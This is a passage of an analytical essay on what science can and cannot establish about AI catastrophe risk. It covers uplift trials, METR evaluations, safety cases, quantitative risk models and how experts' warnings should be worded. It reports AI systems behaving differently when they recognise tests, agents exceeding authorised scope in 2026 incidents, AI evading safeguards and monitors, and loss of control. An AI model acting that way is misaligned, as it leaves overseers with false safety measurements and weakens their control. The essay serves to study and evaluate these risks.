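For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to make a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

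Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. They later calculated that the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

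Their other results suggest that AI gave some help. In the task of growing human cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also combined all the tasks in one statistical model, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned. Other versions of the model did give similar overall estimates.

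A larger trial could settle the matter. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, a trial with a 90 per cent chance of detecting an increase at 95 per cent confidence needs this many people in each group:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Doubling the odds from a base of 6.6 per cent gives a success rate of 12.4 per cent, so n is about 440. The trial would need nearly six times as many people as Hong and colleagues recruited. That would be expensive, but an agency that cared about the answer could afford it, unlike Weinberg's eight billion mice, which nobody could have bought. Whether the models of 2025 help novices with these tasks is therefore a scientific question.

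Even a perfect answer would leave much unknown about the risk of a catastrophe. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and separated them from one another. They did not study how many people would want to misuse such help, whether those people could equip a laboratory, or how far a disease would spread. They also warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because AI could help more if the tools were better and the users more skilled.

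Researchers disagree about whether such studies should aim for a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal hypothesis testing for this purpose and recommends describing in detail how AI changes what people do. These descriptions help show where novices get stuck, but a company that has promised extra precautions once a model passes some threshold needs to know whether the model has passed it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes Anthropic as finding it hard to be confident about this even for the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. This is difficult partly because the field is young. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that there are virtually no established standards for evaluating advanced AI.

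Most capability tests do not involve human participants. METR, an American research organisation, gives AI systems tasks, mainly in software, and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. It then estimates the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. This lets researchers compare systems from different years on a single scale.

AI systems that succeed on such tasks do not always make people more productive. METR (2025) reports finding that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours, but that experienced software developers worked more slowly when they were allowed to use AI. One possible reason is that test tasks have clear instructions and a definite scoring method, while much of a developer's job is deciding what the code should do and whether a change fits the rest of the project.

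The scale also has an upper limit. By May 2026, METR considered values above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. A test cannot distinguish between two systems that both complete nearly all its tasks, and harder tasks are slow to prepare. Adding 20 month-long tasks and timing three people on each would take about 9,600 hours of skilled work, or nearly five years for one person. That is affordable, but the systems would keep improving while METR prepared the tasks.

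### What AI systems tend to do

A system may be able to do something dangerous but never do it. Researchers study tendencies by putting systems in situations where misbehaviour would help them finish a task and counting how often they misbehave.

Sample size is one limit on what test counts can show. If a system never misbehaves in 30,000 tests, the true rate under the same conditions is probably below 1 in 10,000. A system that carries out 10 million tasks a day could still misbehave up to 1,000 times a day. More tests without misbehavior would lower that upper bound.

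The other problem is that the system may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, and more tests of the same kind would not help. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models' awareness of being tested rose during training. Suppose a system misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks and 1 per cent of the tests it does not recognise, but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.1 per cent. If further training raises recognition to 99 per cent, they will measure 0.01 per cent. The system will appear ten times safer, although its behaviour in real use has not changed.

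Tests can also make a system look worse than it is. A scenario that offers an obvious temptation and no honest way to finish the task may produce behaviour that would rarely occur in ordinary work.

Researchers can address both errors by building tests from records of real tasks, looking for remarks about testing in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and comparing its behaviour with and without clues that it is in a test. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set limits beyond which work must stop. The tendencies of present systems are therefore at least partly a scientific matter. They become harder to study as systems improve, though, because a more capable system will probably be better at telling a test from a real task.

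In incidents in 2026, AI agents exceeded the scope that people had authorised. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such case, in which an agent also failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. These incidents show that such behaviour occurs outside invented scenarios, but not how often it occurs or whether it could lead to a catastrophe.

### Access, safeguards and spread

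If a company keeps reliable logs, auditors can mostly determine what access its AI systems have today, including which accounts, tools and computers its agents can use. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI has proposed storing records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter later. But auditors cannot determine what access people will give to future systems. That will depend on what companies find profitable and what governments allow, so this part of the question is trans-scientific in the variability sense.

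Researchers can test safeguards by attacking them. Such tests can show that a safeguard is weak, or that it withstands known attacks, but they cannot give the chance of failure against an opponent who keeps searching for new ones. A determined attacker looks for an attack that works rather than choosing at random, and may find one that the testers never thought of. A capable AI system that was trying to get around its safeguards would pose the same problem.

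Developers respond by combining several safeguards, which raises the same problem as the two emergency pumps. Suppose one AI model monitors another and a third checks the monitor. If all three were trained on similar data, they may share a blind spot. A study of how often such monitors miss the same cases would be feasible and useful.

Spread is the hardest link to study. Researchers have records of how epidemics, blackouts and computer viruses spread, and governments can hold exercises to see how quickly hospitals or electricity companies respond. None of this evidence comes from an event that nearly killed everyone. How far a disaster spread would also depend on what particular officials did in the first days, and perhaps on whether an AI system was working against them.

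### Results that expire

The researchers who studied nuclear workers could combine doses from the 1950s with doses from the 1990s because a gray of gamma radiation does the same thing in any decade. An old study of AI is much harder to combine with a new one because AI systems have changed.

Hong and colleagues added two new models that came out during their eight-week trial. When they published in February 2026, they noted that newer biology tools make fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, a common source of trouble for their participants. Test scores can go out of date just as quickly. On Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security puzzles, one of OpenAI's leading models solved 12.5 per cent in May 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent in autumn 2025.

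Widespread use of AI can also ruin the comparison an experiment relies on, as it did in the two METR developer trials that Cotra mentioned. In the first, which used data from February to June 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, with an interval from 2 to 39 per cent. METR began the second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In both trials, developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one.

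METR (2026) explained in February why it did not trust the results. More developers than before refused to take part, because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken.

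The missing tasks probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose AI saves 10 per cent of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 60 per cent on the other half, and all the tasks are equally long. The average saving is 35 per cent. If the developer withholds half of the tasks on which AI saves 60 per cent, the average saving on the rest is 27 per cent.

In METR's raw figures, the ten developers who had returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4 per cent less, but both intervals included zero. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

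Biology trials may have the same problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants in the group without AI can use it at home. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the participants' devices, but four of the 76 people in the group without AI still reported using it occasionally.

METR is considering several new designs, each with a drawback. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing which to submit, but the tasks would be less like their normal work. Assigning each developer to use AI either always or never would also reduce selective submission, but would drive away even more of the people who dislike working without AI.

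A two-year study of one AI model may produce a correct answer and still fail Weinberg's criterion, because the answer comes too late for the decision it was meant to inform. A trend across many models stays useful for longer than a single result, but using it to predict the next model assumes that the trend will continue.

### Risk assessments and safety cases

Even good results about single links do not establish how large a risk is, so some researchers have tried to combine them as reactor engineers do. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why AI assessors cannot simply copy engineers' fault trees. Unlike a power grid, a neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates. Its behaviour can change with each round of training, and it may fail in ways nobody had listed. They therefore ask assessors to place each risk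 in a broad band, such as a tenfold range of likelihood, and to record their reasons. Bands avoid false precision, but assessors still have to judge which one is right.

A worked example concerns cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from simple email fraud to espionage by a powerful state. Each model multiplies four factors:

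yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success causes a $200,000 loss. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises all four numbers by half, the expected loss rises about fivefold, to $101 million a year.

The numbers in the nine models have different origins:

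| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| The four factors without AI | Incident data and case studies, with corrections from experts |
| What AI systems can do | Scores on two sets of computer-security tasks |
| How much a given score changes each factor | Judgement by human or simulated experts |

The last row matters most because it connects the tests to the harm. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each specialist had to make about 50 estimates for a single model of ransomware attacks on small companies, discuss them with the others and then revise them. This was too slow to repeat for every model, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, and used those answers for all nine models.

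In the ransomware model, the simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences multiply, as they do in Carlsmith's six steps, and the human experts' estimate of how much AI increased total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. In the espionage model, the simulated experts' answers implied that current AI made attackers *less* dangerous, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

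The models suggested that the AI of late 2025 had increased the risk in seven of the nine cases. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help specialists find exactly where they disagree. That aim is reasonable, as Rasmussen's reactor study was also more useful for comparing weaknesses than for its total. The models assume that attackers have full use of an AI system's dangerous abilities, so they do not estimate how likely attackers are to get past the safeguards. They also estimate financial losses, which no one can convert into a chance of extinction.

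A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. One common type for AI is the inability argument, which might run as follows:

1. To help with a serious cyberattack, a system would need certain skills.
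2. The developer's tests cover those skills.
3. The testers got the best performance the system can give.
4. The system failed the tests.
5. Therefore the system cannot give serious help with such an attack.

Only the fourth step is a measurement. The others depend on specialists' judgement, and specialists may overlook one of the system's skills or a better way of prompting it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) tried to quantify their confidence in an argument of this type. They found it difficult, but the attempt helped them improve the argument.

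Feakins and colleagues make the broader criticism that AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished system is safe because its developer has found nothing wrong with it. To show that an aircraft is safe, engineers cite both its tests and the decisions that made a crash unlikely, from the first design to the last inspection. The criticism is fair, and AI developers could keep much better records of how they train and contain their systems. But aircraft engineers can justify their design choices because they understand how metal and engines behave. AI developers have no comparable theory of how training produces a system's behaviour, so even a complete record of their decisions would support a weaker argument for safety.

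OpenAI accepts part of this. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any of the most advanced training continues, which would move the argument to an earlier stage. The company described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

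### From the links to an overall probability

Each link contains some questions that researchers can answer now, some they may learn to answer, and some they probably cannot answer in advance.

| Link | Answerable now | May become answerable | Probably not answerable in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a present system does on defined tasks | How well test results predict success outside tests | What systems not yet invented will be able to do |
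| Tendency | How often a present system misbehaves in given tests | Whether it behaves the same way in real use | How far more capable systems will behave |
| Access | What a company's systems can reach today | How often people exceed the rules on access | What access people will choose to give |
| Safeguards | Whether known attacks succeed | How often different safeguards fail together | Whether they would stop an attack nobody has thought of |
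| Spread | How past disasters spread | How well emergency services respond in exercises | Whether a new kind of disaster would stop short of extinction |

Because of the last column, no one can calculate the overall probability, however good the work in the other columns becomes. Suppose researchers had established that each of the first four links had a probability of exactly 50 per cent. Their product would be 6.25 per cent. If informed people put the chance of unlimited spread anywhere from 0.1 to 50 per cent, the total would lie between 0.006 and 3.1 per cent, a 500-fold range.

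Like Carlsmith's figure, that total would cover only one route to disaster. It would also cover only one generation of systems, whereas the probability of extinction by 2100 has to include every system people build before then.

The product of these probabilities can never be larger than the smallest of them. If good evidence showed that a system had less than one chance in 10,000 of being able to carry out a necessary step, the risk from that system by that route would also be below one in 10,000, whatever anyone believed about the other steps. Evidence that a system can carry out the step does not show that the risk is high, because the other probabilities may still be small. Studies of single steps can therefore sometimes rule out a particular danger from a particular system, but developers would have to repeat them for each new model.

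## What may scientists claim about AI catastrophe?

Weinberg gave scientists two duties in debates over questions that science cannot answer: to make clear where science ends, and to use what they know about related questions to bring some order to the argument. For example, a reactor engineer cannot say whether all the safety rods will ever fail together, but can say what would happen if they did and correct anyone who gets that wrong.

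Weinberg did not think the first duty was easy. Experts often disagree about how far their expertise extends, and he thought that someone with a position or status to protect would find it hard to admit that science could not answer a question. His example was the dispute over low-level radiation, in which John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin disagreed with most other nuclear scientists.

### Gofman and Tamplin

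Gofman and Tamplin worked at Lawrence Livermore, a federal weapons laboratory in California. Around 1970 they argued that American radiation limits were far too loose. They calculated that if everyone in the country received the permitted average of 170 millirem a year, cancer would eventually kill about 32,000 more Americans each year. Most nuclear scientists rejected this, and the argument became bitter. Weinberg complained that neither side would say that nobody could resolve the question.

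The calculation that the limits would kill 32,000 people a year was reasonable as a conditional claim. It assumed that harm was proportional to dose at levels too low to study, and that everyone received the full permitted average, although most people lived nowhere near a reactor. Under the same assumptions, the slope from the 2023 study of nuclear workers gives a similar result. Each year of exposure at 170 millirem would cause about 18 cancer deaths per 100,000 people, or about 36,000 among the 200 million Americans of 1970. People who stated the death toll without these assumptions claimed too much, as did those who replied that 170 millirem was harmless, since nobody had found a threshold below which radiation did no harm.

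Weinberg thought the debate would have been far more sensible if both sides had admitted this at the start. People could then have begun with the moral question of how much possible harm to accept.

He promoted nuclear power, so he was not a neutral observer. Telling critics that their question has no answer can also help keep the existing rules in place. "Unresolvable" was too strong, because later studies of exposed workers did narrow the range of plausible answers. A more accurate statement in 1970 would have been that nobody could measure the effect of 170 millirem, that reasonable assumptions gave anything from no deaths to tens of thousands, and that following exposed people for several decades would help narrow that range.

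### Four kinds of statement

Scientists who speak about AI catastrophe make four kinds of statement, and they owe their listeners something different with each.

| Kind of statement | Where its authority comes from | What the speaker owes the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Reported finding | Evidence that other people can check | The evidence, and how far it reaches |
| Conditional claim | Evidence that the condition would lead to the result | All the important conditions, and whether anyone knows how likely they are |
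| Personal probability | The speaker's own judgement | A label saying so, a definite event and date, and the main reasons |
| Recommendation | Facts and values together | The values assumed, the costs, and how large a risk would justify it |

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, made three of these kinds of statement in a short talk to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He reported that AI systems now write almost all the code at the leading companies (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He said that if the companies automated the rest of their research, they would have groups of AI agents hundreds of times larger than the group of about a thousand that had attacked the software platform Hugging Face that summer. On when AI systems would be able to do the whole research process, he said, "I personally would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028."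 A senator could accept the report about code while rejecting the guess about timing.

In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more (Clark, 2026). He said he had reached this view reluctantly from public information.

A personal judgement is harder to use without a number or a date. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". One reader may take that to mean a 1 per cent chance within five years, and another a 30 per cent chance within one year.

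Speakers also tend to leave out the parts of an argument that listeners most need, mostly the links in conditional claims and the values behind recommendations. *Why They Disagree* used language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. About 91 per cent of the factual premises and 95 per cent of the forecasts were explicit, but speakers left unstated about a third of their causal premises and more than 40 per cent of their value judgements. These figures are approximate because the researchers had to infer the unstated premises, and the guests on one podcast may not be typical.

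### Warnings

The best-known warning is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published in May 2023. It calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Many leading AI researchers signed it.

The sentence is a recommendation. It assumes there is a risk but does not state how large. Someone who put the probability of extinction at 1 per cent could sign it, and so could someone who put it at 50 per cent. This helps the statement attract signatures, but they show only that the signatories thought the danger large enough to deserve attention from governments. The signatories also did not say what governments should give up to deal with it. A reader who sees a list of famous scientists could easily mistake their recommendation for a finding.

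Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, privately briefed members of Congress on 16 September 2026. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* quotes his later remarks about the briefing, which include all four kinds of statement.

Hinton said that "AI is designing better AI". This is a finding, but an imprecise one, because people still direct most of the research. He then said of AI, "It is going to get out of control unless we do something." This is a conditional claim, like Weinberg's about the safety rods, but it has much less support. No tested theory shows that AI will escape control if governments do nothing, so the claim is itself a personal judgement.

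When asked how long lawmakers had, he said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." This estimate depends on how fast AI improves and how fast Congress can act, and his scientific work is relevant only to the first. His last point, that "we need to slow down", is a recommendation. He didn't need to cite sources in a conversation with reporters, but he could have used a phrase such as "my own guess is" to show them which parts were science.

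Twelve days later, Hinton and 21 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a paper that treats these differences much more carefully. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) discusses whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less.

Chan and colleagues begin with reported findings. At Anthropic, for example, the share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. These figures come from the company itself. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that much of the relevant data exists only inside such companies, which is one reason they want governments to require standard reports.

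Chan and colleagues' main calculation is conditional. It assumes that AI systems do all the work of improving AI software. Each improvement adds to the workforce that makes the next one, but improvements also become harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on a quantity called *r*. In a simple version of the model, doubling all the research done so far produces *r* doublings in the software's efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before if *r* is more than 1, and more time if *r* is less than 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

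The result is sensitive to *r*. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. If *r* is 1.5, each later doubling takes about 21 per cent less time than the previous one, and progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. If *r* is 1.2, reaching that speed takes about 33 months. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the previous one, and progress slows.

Chan and colleagues also list possible obstacles to the explosion, so readers know what would have to be true for the calculation to hold. One is that experiments may need more computing power as AI models grow. They say that if this need grows in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone could not cause the explosion. They describe the evidence on such obstacles as mixed and in some cases indirect.

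Their abstract is less careful than the main text. It says AI is "on track" to take over most of this research within a few years, whereas the main text refers to some tentative extrapolations of recent trends. GovAI, the research organisation where Chan works, has a summary on its website, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which calls the evidence preliminary but does not mention that it is mixed. The executive summary of Rasmussen's reactor study had a similar fault. This matters because far more people read summaries than papers.

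The paper says that a loss of control "could potentially" lead, in the extreme case, to human extinction. This is a claim about whether extinction is possible, not how likely it is. The paper's recommendations require different levels of risk to justify them. Requiring companies to report how much of their research is automated would be a small burden and could be worthwhile even if the danger were small. A speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities, which GovAI's summary also suggests, needs a stronger case because it could delay medical and other benefits.

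More than 100 experts contributed to the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 and chaired by Bengio. They summarise the evidence for governments, describe how people might lose control of AI, and report that experts disagree about how likely this is, but they make no recommendations. Bengio argued for policies in a separate document, so readers could accept the report's review of the evidence without accepting his policies.

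### Reassurances

Scientists who say there is little danger have the same duties. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues responded to the 2023 statement in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, where they called extinction from a rogue AI system "an extremely unlikely scenario" and gave several reasons.

They argue that one species usually causes the extinction of another by competing for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment, and that AI does none of these things to people at present. The spread of plants probably helped cause a mass extinction of animals, many of them more intelligent than plants, so intelligence is not the deciding factor. AI systems also depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent system would presumably want to keep people alive. It could do without them only if mining, shipping, power plants and factories all ran by themselves.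 Automating all of this would take a long time and give people many chances to step in.

The point about present systems is a finding that few people would dispute. The point about dependence is a conditional claim that leaves out some conditions. It assumes that the system wants to go on existing and understands what it needs. Richards and colleagues note that a simple, faulty system in control of nuclear weapons could kill many people, and such a system would not have to want anything. The argument also covers only AI systems that act on their own, so it does not show that extinction is unlikely when people use AI as a weapon.

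"Extremely unlikely" is a personal probability with no number and no date. It is as vague as Christiano's "meaningful risk", and the two phrases might mean the same probability. The reasons given for it support a low probability for the next few years better than for the rest of the century, because they depend on how long it takes to automate the physical economy.

Two of their other arguments are weak. They compare AI to an asteroid strike, which they say society sensibly treats as a low priority because it is improbable. But nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe the way scientists can calculate how often asteroids strike. They also suggest that most AI researchers must think extinction is very unlikely, because these researchers have not stopped working on AI or called for governments to control it like nuclear weapons. But people may carry on with dangerous work because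 they think they can make it safer, or because somebody else would do it anyway. When AI Impacts asked researchers directly, the median answers were 5 and 10 per cent.

Their recommendation is better explained than the one in the 2023 statement, so readers who disagree can see which values they are rejecting. They say that preventing the suffering existing technology can cause should come first, that governments and researchers have limited attention, and that some research on extinction should continue.

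A company may also offer reassurance when it assesses its own product. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document on testing and safety released with the model in September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low". Misalignment means an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Tests can show how the model behaves, but rating the risk "low" also takes judgement about what the tests missed and how much harm misalignment would cause. A risk of 1 in 1,000 might seem low for a computer failure and intolerable for a disaster that killed everyone, so "low" is informative only with a stated scale, period and kind of harm.

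The rating is compatible with the company's own warnings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, might increase the risk that people lose control. That warning is about future models, while the rating covers a single existing one. "Might increase" is also a very weak claim, since even a slight chance of a slight increase would make it true.

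### Speakers who work for developers

A vice president at Google co-wrote the reassuring essay. Pachocki, Clark and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who signed the September warning, also work for companies that develop or sell AI. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, says that these three signed in a personal capacity. Signing that way makes clear that their companies have not adopted the recommendations, but it does not change their salaries or shares.

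An AI company has an obvious reason to say that its products are safe, and it may also have reasons to issue warnings. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price quotes a *Nature* editorial which claimed that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening arguments for regulation. Such talk plausibly attracts investment, but the claim that it weakens arguments for regulation fits poorly with the September paper, which asks governments to put auditors inside the companies.

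In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) considers self-interest too glib an explanation for disagreement about AI. Many people who worry about extinction have given up fortunes they could have made by building AI, and sceptics want to stay alive as much as anyone else. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, according to Fourlis (2026) in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, and Kokotajlo gave a similar reason for leaving OpenAI. These sacrifices are good evidence that the people who made them are sincere, but they don't show that their views are correct.

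A listener can allow for a speaker's interests without assuming dishonesty. Suppose a company would rate 95 per cent of its low-risk models as "low", but also 70 per cent of its riskier ones. A listener who at first thought a model equally likely to be low-risk or riskier should be only 58 per cent confident that it is low-risk after hearing a "low" rating. If an independent assessor would rate 90 per cent of low-risk models and only 20 per cent of riskier ones as "low", the same rating from the assessor should raise the listener's confidence to 82 per cent. The company would be believable if it rated its own model as risky, because it would do so six times as often for a riskier model as for a low-risk one.

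A speaker's interests matter most when listeners have to rely on the speaker's judgement. If a company publishes the transcripts of its tests, outsiders can check a finding regardless of what the company hoped to find, but nobody can check a personal probability this way.

### The case for restraint

Weinberg quoted the journalist Robert Bartley, who asked what scientists have to offer if they do not keep some detachment and self-restraint. Bartley wrote that if every question is political, people might as well leave them all to the politicians. Weinberg was thinking of the American debate over missile defence, in which he believed scientists had shown too little discipline.

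Scientists risk using their authority in a subject they know to make claims about one they don't. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off and added, "I speak as an expert in explosives." Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, but his experience was with chemical explosives, which work differently from an atomic bomb. Someone who designs neural networks is in a similar position when predicting how governments will behave or whether a damaged civilisation would recover.

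Borrowed authority can also hide a value judgement. Weinberg quoted the political theorist Harold Laski, who warned in 1930 that whenever experts go beyond pure fact, they bring in values that deserve no more weight than anyone else's. For example, when a biologist calls a danger unacceptable, their expertise covers the danger itself but not how much of it people should accept.

The second danger is that people will stop listening to scientists. If no disaster has happened by the autumn of 2027, many will say that Hinton was wrong, although he gave a deadline for action, not a date for catastrophe. A failed prediction by a famous scientist could damage trust in better-supported findings, such as those about how AI agents behave in tests. Unqualified reassurance carries the same risk if something goes badly wrong.

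These are good reasons for scientists to speak carefully, but not to stay silent. If they say nothing, officials may assume there is nothing to worry about, or may turn to people who know less. Until shortly before Weinberg wrote, Soviet pressurised water reactors had no containment buildings, because their engineers insisted that an accident serious enough to need one was not credible. The Soviet public had little chance to hear anyone challenge this. Weinberg thought open debate had helped make American reactors safer, though he admitted it also caused confusion.

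Scientists can also speak early and precisely. Some biologists were working towards making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the normal ones. Nielsen describes how many of them helped explain the danger in *Science* and publicly gave up the work. They feared that immune systems would fail to recognise the bacteria, which could then spread unchecked and wipe out many species. Their claim was conditional, since nobody had made such an organism, but they knew the biology and were giving up their own research.

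### Big bang, low bar

Price makes the most direct case for speaking. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He thinks scientists and journalists need a slogan for this, as they have for the difference between correlation and causation, and suggests "big bang, low bar".

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, had warned six months earlier that the seals might fail. The night before the launch they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Their managers first agreed, then overruled them under pressure from NASA. The engineers relied on their knowledge of the seals, without any large trials.

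NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but engineers at the agency thought the real rate was about one in 100. The shuttle had already flown 24 times without a disaster. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights was 79 per cent, so the record was no reason to dismiss their estimate.

The principle can be written as a rule. If C is the cost of a precaution, H is the harm it would prevent, and p is the probability of that harm without it, then the precaution is worthwhile when:

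p > C / H

Suppose that each of 8 billion lives is worth $1 million, so that extinction would cost $8,000 trillion. Suppose also that a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk. A research programme costing $100 million would then be worthwhile if the probability of extinction was above 1 in 8 million. A restriction on AI costing $1 trillion would be worthwhile only if the probability was above 1 in 800.

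This is why Price puts a heavier burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger. Anyone who says that it does not deserve even research has to defend a probability below 1 in 8 million, and nobody has evidence for one. He criticised *Nature* on these grounds for a 2023 editorial that dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering narratives". He argued that the editors could not have had the expertise to be so sure that the warnings were wrong, though he did not claim that the warnings were right.

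But the formula also shows the limits of the principle. The more a precaution costs, the more probable a disaster must be to justify it, so people who want expensive restrictions also have a burden of proof. The formula gives only this threshold, not the actual probability of the disaster. A scientist can therefore say that nobody can rule a disaster out and that it deserves study, without having any grounds for saying it is likely.

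Critics object that Price's principle would forbid almost everything, because anyone could demand action by inventing a bad enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that people should rely on the experts who raise the concern, and that the probabilities they give for AI are "very far from tiny". This only partly answers the objection, because those figures are personal probabilities. They are a good reason to investigate, since informed people hold them for reasons that others can examine, but they do not measure the risk.

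Warnings and reassurances may need different amounts of evidence, depending on what the speaker wants people to do, but the same standard of honesty applies to both. A scientist who says "I think the risk is 30 per cent" should make clear that the number is a guess, and so should one who says "I think it is one in a million".

### What agreement adds

Agreement among experts gives a joint statement more weight than an individual one when they are reporting a finding, because many people have had the chance to look for mistakes. It adds much less weight when they are all guessing.

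If *n* people guess independently, their errors tend to cancel, and the average becomes more reliable as *n* grows. But experts on AI read the same papers and talk to one another. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, the guesses of *n* people are worth only this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the 22 people who wrote the September paper had errors with a correlation of 0.3, they would be equivalent to about three independent guessers, and a thousand people would be equivalent to 3.3. The 0.3 is invented, because nobody can measure the real correlation without knowing the true probability. If everyone made the same mistake, adding more people would not reduce it at all.

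A list of names also does not show who was asked and refused. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, a Romanian news report, reports that Yann LeCun did not take part in the September paper. Hinton and Bengio, the other two researchers often called the godfathers of modern AI, both did.

Agreement between opponents is more informative than agreement between allies. *Why They Disagree* found that the two sides in the argument about extinction rarely disagree about present facts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about what AI can do now and agree that extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Because they disagree so strongly, a listener has good reason to accept the description of today's systems that they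 share.

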